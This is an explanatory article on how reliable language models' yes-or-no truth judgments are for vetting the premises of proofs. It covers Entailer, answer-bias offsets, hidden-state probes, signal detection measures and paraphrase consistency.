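# How reliable a language model's yes-or-no truth judgments are for checking the premises of a proof

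## How a yes-or-no question came to certify premises

Premise vetting, also called self-querying, is a technique in automated question answering. A program has a language model (software that learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) write out reasons for an answer. The program then asks the model whether each reason is true, and keeps only those the model affirms as premises. The result is a short argument in plain English that a person can read and dispute. Language models also write fluent reasons for wrong answers, and asking a second question is an easy way to remove some of them. But in the basic form of the technique nobody looks the premises up, so the argument depends on the model's own judgment that they are true.

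A small proof might show that a paperclip is made of metal from two facts, that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. The sentence to prove is the hypothesis, and the two facts that support it are the premises. Language researchers use "entail" loosely, to mean that a person who accepted the premises would normally go on to accept the hypothesis. A premise can have premises of its own, and several such steps together form an entailment tree, with the hypothesis at the root and the sentences with no further premises at the leaves. Here a model wrote the leaves, which in a textbook proof would be axioms or given facts.

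### How Entailer scores a proof

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) used the paperclip to illustrate Entailer, a question-answering system they built at the Allen Institute for AI. Several earlier programs could chain plain sentences into proofs, but someone had to supply the facts, and a chain could stop when it reached one of them. Entailer's premises came from the model, so the system needed another basis for stopping a chain and trusting the premise at its end. It used the model's yes, when asked whether the premise was true, for both purposes.

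One model does all the central work. It is a version of T5-11B, a language model with about 11 billion adjustable parameters, which the team trained further on three tasks. Given a hypothesis, it writes premises. Given a single sentence, it returns a direct score from 0 to 1, taken from the probability of the output word "true" or "false", and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Given premises and a hypothesis together, it scores the inference, that is, whether the hypothesis would follow if the premises were true. The program around the model then works like this:

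1. Rewrite each answer option as a declarative sentence, which becomes a hypothesis.
2. Have the model write premises for the hypothesis. In the fuller configuration the program draws six candidate sets for the top hypothesis, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Query the model on every premise by itself, then on the inference. Throw out the candidate set if any of these scores falls below 0.5.
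4. Multiply the scores within each surviving set and keep the set with the highest product.
5. Treat each premise in that set as a hypothesis in its own right and start again, down to a depth limit (three in the deepest experiments).

The program does this for every option and answers with the one whose proof scores highest. For a single step the score is:

proof score = (direct score of premise 1) × (direct score of premise 2) × … × (score of the inference)

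For the paperclip example, Tafjord and colleagues report a direct score of 0.995 for "A paperclip is made of steel" and 0.998 for the inference. They give no score for "Steel is a metal". If that premise also scores 0.995, the proof's score is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.998, or about 0.988.

A proof's score is the product of its parts' scores, none of which exceeds 1, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Adding a premise either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Errors in the verdicts compound in much the same way as a proof grows.

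Once the program looks for deeper support, a sentence can have two scores: its direct score and the proof score from the premises beneath it. The program uses the higher score in the product one level up. For example, if it finds an argument for "A paperclip is made of steel" that scores 0.97, it drops the argument because the direct score of 0.995 is higher, and the sentence stays a leaf. The top hypothesis, however, always takes its proof score, because Tafjord and colleagues wanted every answer to come with a proof. The top hypothesis about the paperclip therefore gets 0.988 even if the model would have given it a direct score of 0.999.

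A proof helps most when the model's score for the conclusion is inconclusive but its scores for the premises are high. For example, the model gave an inconclusive score to the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high scores to the claims that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. A proof adds little for "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", since the model already gives that sentence a very high score.

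Entailer was trained to say yes to statements that crowdworkers would call generally true in school science. The team started with EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions with hand-built entailment trees, and used 1,313 of the questions for training. EntailmentBank contains only good arguments, so the team generated bad ones by running an early version of the system on wrong answers to the questions. One of these arguments was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers marked the premises true, false or unclear, which added 7,013 labelled sentences. The team instructed them to say yes if a sentence was generally true in a commonsense way, even if it had exceptions. General-purpose chatbots are trained differently, so results for Entailer may not apply to them, or the reverse.

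### What the paper called belief

Tafjord and colleagues describe the vetting step as a check that the model itself believes the premises. They use a deliberately simple definition of belief, in which a model believes a sentence if it answers yes when asked whether the sentence is true. They note that a definition could require more, such as a yes to paraphrases of the sentence and to what follows from it, and richer accounts of belief require more still. They did not test for any of these additional requirements.

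A second term in the paper, "truthful," is easier to misread. It describes a proof whose premises reflect the model's beliefs in this sense. In an imagined dialogue near the end of the paper, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and the reply is yes, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. This proof is wrong because copper is not magnetic, but it is truthful by the paper's definition if the model affirms both premises.

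The Entailer paper lists as a limitation that the model may affirm contradictory statements, which makes it unclear what the model believes, and Entailer does nothing about such cases. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) measured a closely related problem in a follow-up paper, *Language Models with Rationality*, using the same definition of belief and Entailer's model. In their opening example, the model affirms that giraffes give live birth and also that spiders do, with more confidence about the spiders. They collected the rules whose premises the model affirmed and counted how often it rejected the conclusion. It did so for about 12% of the rules on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and for 13% and 14% on two other question sets.

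Their program, REFLEX, repairs such conflicts by flipping the verdicts that carry the lowest penalty for flipping. It reduced violations to around 4% on all three sets, but accuracy rose only from 74.0% to 75.0% on OBQA and changed by half a point or less on the others. In one failure, the model strongly affirmed two falsehoods, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. REFLEX kept both and flipped a correct verdict about river deltas to make it consistent with them.

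### What the evaluation measured

In Entailer's main result, the model was about as accurate when it answered from proofs as when it answered directly. On 500 OBQA questions, the best configuration answered 75.2% correctly from its proofs, and the same model also answered 75.2% correctly when the team simply compared the direct scores of the options. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, the figures were 75.4% with proofs and 74.1% with direct scores, a difference the team does not count as significant. These figures measure only whether the answers were right, and a proof can reach a right answer from a false premise.

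The team had six annotators from the institute read one-step proofs for 100 OBQA questions and check the premises. The annotators rated about 90% of the vetted premises correct, were unsure about nearly all the rest, and answered "no" for only one. They also judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of the proofs, compared with 34% for the explanations of Macaw, an earlier question-answering system.

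The 90% figure is the closest the paper comes to measuring how accurate a yes is, but all 100 questions in the sample had been answered correctly. It is much easier to find true premises that support a true conclusion than a false one, so the sample favors cases where vetting was easy.

In a separate analysis, Tafjord and colleagues went through the 51 OBQA questions where the proof led to a wrong answer and the direct score would have led to the right one. They attributed 33% of these errors to false beliefs, 47% to bad reasoning and 20% to flawed questions. One of the false beliefs, that plants crowd together to save water as water runs short, supported the claim that plants in a desert grow closer together. The inference is fine, but the premise is false, and it still passed the model's yes-or-no check.

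Even this sample is a favorable one. At 75.2% accuracy, the system got 124 of the 500 questions wrong, so the 51 are fewer than half of its failures. In the other 73, the direct score also picked a wrong answer. False yeses are probably more common there, though the paper does not report this.

### Later systems still ask

Entailer is no longer current, but systems published in 2025 and 2026 still decide what enters an argument by asking a language model about it.

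*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) addresses logic problems that leave some obvious background fact unstated. When a conventional logic solver gets stuck, the team's program, ARGOS, has a language model propose an if-then rule and score it for common sense and relevance. Both scores need only exceed 0.3. On some of the problem sets, the prompt asks whether the rule seems contradictory, and the score is the probability of "No", which is weaker support than a "Yes" to whether the rule is true. The team reviewed by hand 50 rules scored by Llama 3 8B (a small open model) and found the commonsense verdict right for 76% of them. Removing the check lowered accuracy on 108 problems only from 81% to 79%, a difference of about two problems.

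A closely related method is to have a language model judge the premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates a model's written reasoning into formal logic and has a solver test each step. The solver cannot determine whether a commonsense premise is acceptable, so a language model judges that. The judge accepted 84% of such premises in a set of tax-law questions and 93% in a biomedical set. These figures show how often the judge accepted a premise, not how many of the premises were acceptable.

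Other programs keep the number and apply no cut-off. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that builds a small tree of arguments for and against a claim. The program gives each argument a starting score by questioning the model directly, then uses a formula to combine the scores into a verdict on the claim. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares this direct questioning with three more elaborate measures of a model's confidence, which sample several outputs and check how much they agree. Direct questioning did best in 25 of 36 combinations of model, data and settings, and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11.

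That result favours asking the model directly, although the study used three fairly small models, ran each combination once, and judged the methods only by whether the verdict on the final claim was right. Direct questioning did best in the comparison, but its results were still not good. It led to the right verdict on 57% to 66% of claims with Llama 3.1 8B and 64% to 82% with GPT-4o-mini.

Another way to certify a leaf is to find it in a document. All three of Entailer's authors also worked on this approach. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) count an answer as grounded only if a tree connects it to statements in a body of text such as Wikipedia. They found that the text often lacks some basic fact that the tree needs, so they add a "microtheory", a compact list of core statements about the topic, which let them ground up to 8% more answers. A language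 model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) writes these statements, but a person can read the list once and correct it, which is harder with premises that a system writes afresh for every question.

### Stable, held, true

Here, a model's verdict is the yes or no it outputs, and its judgment is its internal assessment of the statement, so far as anyone can infer one. Three questions then arise about any yes in a proof.

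A model's yes should stay the same when the prompt is reworded or hints at what the user would like to hear, and at a minimum when the same question is asked again. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built a logic program that takes the truth of its basic statements from a language model. Such a program assumes that a statement keeps its truth value throughout a proof, but repeated calls to the model might return different values. They therefore take a majority vote over several calls and store the result, which guarantees the same value for the rest of that run but doesn't show that a fresh run would agree.

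Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested a language model as a reviewer of argument diagrams. Its verdicts sometimes differed on identical inputs, and it objected to almost one in ten correct diagrams. The model was checking for structural faults, such as circular arguments, rather than false premises, so these figures do not transfer directly to checking premises.

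A model might output yes for a sentence that its internal processing treats as false, either because it usually outputs yes for short declarative sentences or because the question seems to invite that answer. Entailer's definition of belief excludes this possibility because it equates the belief with the yes.

**Is the yes true?** This is the only one of the three that the human ratings of Entailer's premises address.

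A model's yes can be stable, held by the model, and true in any combination. A model that learned from its training text that copper is magnetic may say so under every phrasing, with internal states to match. Its yes is then stable and held, but false. A model that affirms everything will affirm that steel is a metal every time. That yes is stable and true, but it provides no evidence, because the same model would affirm that steel is a vegetable. Checking a proof's premises against an encyclopaedia settles whether they are true, but not whether the model's answers are stable or held. Asking the same question a hundred times helps only with stability, and only partly.

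### From hidden state to verdict

To study what a model treats as true, researchers look at the steps that come before its verdict. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model computes a raw score for every token that could come next. The yes-no margin is the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no", so it is positive when "yes" scores higher.

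Cotnareanu and colleagues turn two such raw scores into a number between 0 and 1 by comparing only those two tokens. When "yes" is the favourable answer, their formula amounts to:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A margin of zero gives a score of 0.5, and a margin of about 5.3 gives 0.995, the score for the steel paperclip. ARGOS's threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a margin of about −0.85, so ARGOS can accept a rule even when the model leans somewhat towards rejecting it.

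A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's hidden states instead of its verdict. It is often just a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. Researchers collect the hidden states a model produces for sentences they know to be true or false, fit the weights so that the sum is high for the true ones, and then try the probe on new sentences. If the probe separates true from false sentences where the model's verdicts do not, the hidden states carry information that the verdicts lack.

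Probes and direct scores are usually compared by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model scores three true sentences at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, and two false ones at 0.90 and 0.60. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Although the ranking is decent, all five scores are above 0.5, so a system that treats any score above 0.5 as a yes would accept all five sentences as premises, including the two false ones.

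## How a score becomes a yes, and why some models say yes to everything

A premise passes vetting when the model outputs "yes", and a short calculation produces that word. Every token in the model's vocabulary has a list of weights as long as the last hidden state. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the token's raw score. The yes-no margin is therefore:

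margin = (weights for "yes" − weights for "no") · hidden state

A simple probe is the same kind of weighted sum, but its weights come from labelled sentences, while the model's weights for "yes" and "no" come from its general training to predict text.

In a forced choice, the program compares only the two answer tokens and picks the higher-scoring one, so the threshold is a margin of zero. In a free-form answer, the model replies as it normally would, and the program looks for a yes or a no in the reply. A verdict can go wrong because false items get higher margins than true ones, because nearly all the margins fall on the same side of zero, or because the reply contains no usable answer.

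### A model that affirmed every conclusion

Researchers measured these failures separately in a study published in September 2026. They showed language models some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 trials used 30 logical structures. The conclusion was valid in half the trials, and in the rest the researchers had made a valid conclusion invalid with a single change, such as swapping a name, reversing who did what to whom, or adding a negation.

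Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered yes on all 1,200 trials. It was right on half of them because half the conclusions were valid. Judged by its answers alone, the model could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The model's margins ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.759 for a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.964 when tested on logical structures it had not been fitted to. Some information was lost between the hidden state and the margin, but far more was lost when the margin was turned into a yes or no.

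The model said yes to everything because of the threshold offset. All 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The margins were mostly in the right order, but those of the spoiled conclusions were also above zero, so the model said yes to them too.

The probe picked up on more than logic. A probe given only the conclusion still reached 0.817, because some spoiled conclusions look odd by themselves, and it reached 0.933 on negated conclusions. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from conclusions in which the team swapped the roles, as in "Anna taught Ben" for "Ben taught Anna". Both versions use the same words and are equally plausible. On these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

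### Moving the threshold

If the offset is the problem, a single adjusted cut-off should fix most of it. The team found the margin that worked best as the cut-off for a yes on 29 of the structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

The fitted cut-off was a margin of about 2.93, which converts to a score of about 0.95. Entailer's rule of accepting anything above 0.5 would have accepted every conclusion. Even a score of 0.9 was evidence against the conclusion in this case, because it fell below the cut-off. Entailer's own model had been trained on sentences labelled true and false, which probably kept its scores better centred.

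The team got the same 81% without labels by setting the cut-off at the median margin, so that half the answers became yes. This worked because half of the conclusions were valid, but someone checking premises doesn't know what share of them is true. If 80 of 100 premises are true, a cut-off at the median keeps 50 and rejects at least 30 true ones. Another known shortcut is to replace the conclusion with meaningless filler and measure how strongly the model favors yes or no. This brought accuracy to only 55.9%, and the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations depending on the filler.

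Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted cut-off. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the share of positive margins fell from 100% to 52.2%, and accuracy reached 81.4%. The AUROC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893), so the examples mostly taught the model where to put the cut-off between yes and no, and did little to help it tell valid conclusions from spoiled ones. Worked examples are therefore useful to anyone who can see a model's text but not its scores. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, presumably because it did additional work on the problem.

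The offset also explained most of the change in accuracy when the team changed the prompt. They tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. Across the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, the Spearman rank correlation between the size of the offset and accuracy was −0.93, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell at every increase in the offset. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was no better than chance, however good the ranking was. The same model could answer yes to everything with one wording and no to everything with another.

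Part of that correlation is expected, since a large offset necessarily produces wrong answers on a balanced set. Accuracy also depends on the ranking, but within each model, the AUROC of the margins varied between two and eight times less across prompts than accuracy did. The one-number correction removed most of the differences in accuracy between prompts. For Qwen3-4B, it reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

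A cut-off fitted for one phrasing of the question worked only partly for another. It was 77% to 83% accurate when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% accurate when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. A developer who rewords the vetting question therefore has to measure the offset again.

Training a model to be a helpful assistant did not create this habit of saying yes. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, before any such training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered yes to nearly everything. The base version of Qwen3-4B was close to centred.

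### Larger models and replies without an answer

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, did not have the offset in the standard prompt:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive margins | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of margins | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
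| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free-form answers even though it was slightly better in the forced choice. Its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of 1,200 cases, and the team counted those as wrong. It was right in 93.7% of the remaining replies. A vetting program that treats a missing yes as a no would throw out true premises, and the developer could easily blame this on gaps in the model's knowledge.

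The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 and then 0.008. The probe still had some value, since on the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe fitted to other structures was right 63.4% of the time. But for most purposes, someone who has the scores of a model this size would gain little by also reading its hidden states.

A model can also say yes to everything when it barely distinguishes true statements from false ones. On a set of maze problems, Qwen3-0.6B answered yes every time, as it had on the logic problems, so the answers alone could not distinguish the two cases. On the harder mazes, which took four to six steps, the margins reached an AUROC of only 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so a new cut-off would have helped very little.

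These results come from synthetic problems in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The problems also tested whether a conclusion follows from premises in the prompt. Entailer uses that question to score an inference, but it checks a premise by prompting the model to judge whether a single sentence is true, which the model can do only from what it learned in training. The offset could be larger or smaller for that question, but it is still possible because the model's answer is calculated from the margin in the same way.

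### When the ranking runs backwards

In the other 30 prompt configurations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, for example "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. With one order of the options, the margins of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03, which means they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The same model reached 0.979 when it answered with words, so it had apparently got the verdicts right but attached them to the wrong letters.

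Moving the threshold can't fix an inverted ranking, because it changes how many items count as yes but not their order, so the program always accepts the false items first. After correction, accuracy in these cases stayed at about 50%. Swapping the two letters would have fixed the problem, but a developer would need some labelled examples to discover that they were reversed.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues against the idea that a badly placed threshold explains the gap between what models represent and what they answer. He asked six small open models, before and after assistant training, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Most of the models hardly varied their answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. OLMo 2 called 89% of a set of short chat messages AI-written when the options were in one order,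 and none of them when the order was switched.

That much looks like an offset, but several models also ranked the texts in the wrong order. The assistant version of Qwen3-8B generally gave newspaper articles by a human journalist higher scores for "AI" than the AI-written ones, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.24. As Laubrock notes, a general lean towards one answer raises or lowers every score alike, so it can't reverse their order. Judging authorship differs from judging truth, and a model may simply have learned the wrong signs of AI writing. The reversed rankings are still a reason to check how a model ranks some sentences with known answers before adjusting the cut-off.

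### Judges that lean towards yes

Psychologists have a standard way to separate a poor judge from a biased one, called signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models. It needs two rates, the share of true items that get a yes (the hit rate, H) and the share of false items that get a yes (the false-alarm rate, F). A function called z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

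sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well the judge distinguishes true statements from false ones, and a sensitivity of zero means it is guessing. The criterion is the judge's threshold for saying yes. It is negative for a judge that says yes too easily and positive for one that says no too easily.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as checkers of feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students. The models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Taking those limits as the actual rates, H is 0.96 and F is 0.75, so d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −1.2. The models could partly tell valid feedback from invalid, but they leaned strongly towards yes. A developer who tested them only on valid feedback would have missed how often they accepted invalid feedback.

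The formulas can't be used for Qwen3-0.6B, because both rates are 100%, which makes z infinite. Only the margins show that such a model has any sensitivity.

### Judges that lean towards no

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement the question contains, an effect that survey researchers call acquiescence and estimate at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it, using nine tasks based on legal documents in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. In the yes-no version, it answered whether the clause was valid.

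In English, all five models answered "no" in the yes-no version more often than they chose the equivalent second option in the neutral version. The rate rose from 14% to 41% of items for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37% to 63% for GPT-4o. Many of the additional noes were correct. GPT-4o's correct noes rose by 48% and its wrong ones by 29%, but Gemma 2 27B's wrong noes rose by 330%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

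Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. His evidence is a version of the question that asked whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant the clause was valid. But the models may instead have leaned towards rejecting whatever the question proposed, or the double negative may have confused them. The counts fit these explanations at least as well. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Valid" or its equivalent 2,915 times in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have answered "no" about 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed. It did so 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen "Valid" in the neutral version. Braun finds an increase in "no" answers for four of the models because he compares them with the neutral count for the opposite option.

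His tasks gave the model a text to judge. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing how models check premises, because their models had to answer factual questions from memory. For each of four models, they sorted the questions by whether the model had correct, incorrect or no relevant knowledge. They then asked each question twice, once as a yes-no question and once as a choice between two written-out answers equivalent to yes and no.

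For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on questions where the right answer was yes from the accuracy on questions where it was no. A positive difference means the model does better when the right answer is no, as a model that leans towards no would. To get their bias score, they subtracted the difference in the written-out format from the difference in the yes-no format and halved the result. Suppose a model gets 90% of the "no" questions and 60% of the "yes" questions right in the yes-no format, but 80% and 74% with written-out answers. The differences are 0.30 and 0.06, so the bias score is 0.12.

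Models leaned toward "no" most strongly where they lacked the knowledge, and the score there was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. A model that has never come across a fact seems to default to "no" when asked a yes-or-no question, and to do so less when it can choose between two statements. A larger model does not necessarily lean less, since GPT-4o leaned more than the much smaller Mistral 7B.

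Song and colleagues also tried several remedies. Supplying a relevant text reduced the lean towards no, as did allowing the models to answer that they didn't know, which changed more noes than yeses to "don't know". But where Qwen2.5 7B had the right knowledge and had correctly said no, it switched to "don't know" 60% of the time. Using the letters A and B to stand for "Yes" and "No" reduced the lean in three of the four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made it worse in most cases, whereas reasoning reduced Qwen3-0.6B's lean towards yes. The models Song and colleagues tested were from 2024 and had not been trained to reason at length, which may explain the difference.

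A model that leans towards no harms the soundness of proofs less than one that leans towards yes. It rejects some true premises, so the program finds fewer proofs, but the premises it accepts have passed a stricter test. A missing proof can still change the answer when a program, like Entailer, picks the option with the best proof.

### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

When a question ends with "answer yes or no", a model's bias towards replying "no" could be a bias towards the negative verdict, the token "no", or the last option it read. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) uses questions about twenty moral dilemmas, designed to distinguish these biases. Nineteen of the dilemmas come from an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that irrelevant changes to a yes-no question affected models' verdicts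 far more than people's.

He first had the models rate how acceptable an action and its opposite were, using different scales and wordings. He then calculated a stance between −1 and +1 for each dilemma from these ratings. For the frontier models in the July 2026 version, the stance typically varied by only 0.12 to 0.21 between equivalent forms of the question, while stances on different dilemmas were spread over most of the scale. The models therefore had a fairly stable position before they were asked for a yes or a no.

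In one experiment, models gave yes-or-no verdicts on an action. Some questions asked whether the model approved of the action and others whether it opposed it, so "no" sometimes meant rejecting the action and sometimes accepting it. The experiment also reversed the order of "yes" and "no". Results were scored on a scale where 0 is no pull and −1 is a complete pull towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −0.32, of which −0.18 came from the order of the options and −0.14 from the word. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.86, with −0.33 from order and −0.53 from the word. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models stayed within 0.04 of zero. Extended reasoning reduced both effects in the Claude models.

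Huang summarises the effect with one formula:

P = sigmoid((θ ± m) / s)

- P is the probability that the model's verdict supports the action.
- θ (theta) is its stance on the dilemma, taken from the ratings.
- m is the push from the way the question is put. It counts with a plus sign in one version of the question and a minus sign in the reversed version.
- s is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. With a small s, the model goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain support over a narrow range of stances.
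- The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that turned margins into scores earlier, and it keeps P between 0 and 1.

A push towards answering "no" has a large effect when the model is undecided but hardly any when it has a strong stance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, the fitted push was −0.10, and s was between 0.14 and 0.19 for the Claude models. Suppose s is 0.16 and the model is evenly balanced on a dilemma, so θ is 0. It then supports the action 35% of the time when asked whether it approves, and 65% of the time when asked whether it opposes, because answering "no" to the second question counts as support. If θ is 0.8, support is 98.8% with the first question and 99.6% with the second.

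If factual questions behave similarly, a mild push would not change the verdict on "Steel is a metal" but would decide it for obscure or borderline premises. That would fit Song and colleagues' finding that the lean is strongest where the model lacks knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B differs because its offset was large enough to put every margin on the yes side.

Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B to separate the effect of the word from that of the verdict. In the July version, the pull towards a negative verdict was then about zero for every frontier model, although Haiku's error range was wide enough that some pull may have remained. The preference for a position remained, and for Haiku it grew from −0.39 to −0.57. Two small open models still leaned towards the affirmative verdict, Nemotron 3 Nano with the letters A and B (+0.26) and Qwen3.6 with the Chinese words for yes and no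 (+0.29).

A later, much larger version with ten frontier models and about 1.35 million calls weakened the July result. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict even with neutral labels. When Huang reworded the entire question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pull can therefore occur even with neutral labels, but it seems to depend on how the question is worded.

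*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also used neutral letters, in a task where models judged whether texts were positive or negative. Compared with human raters, the models leaned towards "negative" even when they answered with K or L, and they had a separate preference for the word "No". The average lean towards negative judgments was barely distinguishable from zero. Neutral labels may therefore remove the effect of preferring a particular word but leave a real difference in judgment.

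The models Huang tested were most consistent when they did not have to answer yes or no. When they chose directly between two courses of action, the remaining bias was below 0.1 for every model in the July version. In the larger version, he also asked them to state in their own words what they would do, and they gave a definite course of action in 97.5% of replies. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these results don't show that the more consistent answers were more correct.

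## Rewording the question without changing the statement

A program could check the premise "Steel is a metal" by prompting a model with "Is steel a metal?", "Does steel count as a metal?" or "Isn't steel a metal?" All three questions concern the same fact, so a reliable model should give the same judgment each time. If the judgment changes, the cause may be sampling noise, a paraphrase or the form of the question. Sampling noise occurs because models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A paraphrase states the same thing in other words. Making a question negative or adding "right?" changes its form without changing the statement, but it can affect how likely a model is to answer yes and what that yes means.

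Elazar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that superficial changes to a query can change a model's answer. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, still calls this a critical limitation.

### Asking again and asking differently

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured the effects of sampling noise and paraphrase separately. Four models answered 402 questions, about two thirds of them factual and the rest arithmetic problems. Each question came in seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. The team compared pairs of answers to see how often one was right and the other wrong.

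On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in this way 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Different wordings also caused more disagreement than repeated sampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a set where it got only about 1% of the questions right, so there was little room for its results to vary.

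With the randomness switched off, repeated runs of one wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the servers that run a model don't compute exactly the same thing every time. Different wordings differed in correctness in up to 16.4% of cases.

A disagreement rate of about 17% can mean quite different things. If a model answers a question correctly under a share A of its wordings, two randomly chosen wordings give one right and one wrong answer with this probability:

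disagreement = 2 × A × (1 − A)

With A at 0.9 for every question, the rate is 18%. It is also about 17% if the model is consistent on two thirds of the questions and evenly split on the rest. In the second case, a third of its verdicts are worthless and the others are safe. Faghih and colleagues found such differences between real models. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across wordings on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Llama 3 8B was 10 percentage points more likely to be right on all five wordings of a question, and 9.3 points less likely to be right on at least one.

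A premise check needs judgments that stay the same across wordings, since another model usually writes the premises and their wording is partly arbitrary. Asking the same question several times is a poor test of this consistency. In this experiment, the rate at which all five answers were correct was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower with five different wordings than with one wording asked five times. The majority vote that Allen and colleagues take over repeated calls therefore reduces sampling noise but not the effect of wording.

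The team scored the answers for correctness, and most of the questions were not yes-or-no questions. A language model also wrote the paraphrases, and other models checked them for equivalence. Human annotators agreed with that check on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed, so faulty paraphrases probably explain only a small part of the difference.

### Paraphrased opinions

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts directly, but on opinions. They gave five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education, with five paraphrases of each. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", with the randomness setting at zero.

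On average, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave their most common answer to a question for roughly 90% to 91% of its paraphrases. The share was lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. With five paraphrases per question, 90% means that, on average, every two questions produce one answer that differs from the most common one.

This measure favors a model that always gives the same answer. Qwen3-0.6B, which said yes to all 1,200 logic problems, would score 100%. The authors therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

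κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model says yes to 90% of the original questions and 90% of the paraphrases. Even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33.

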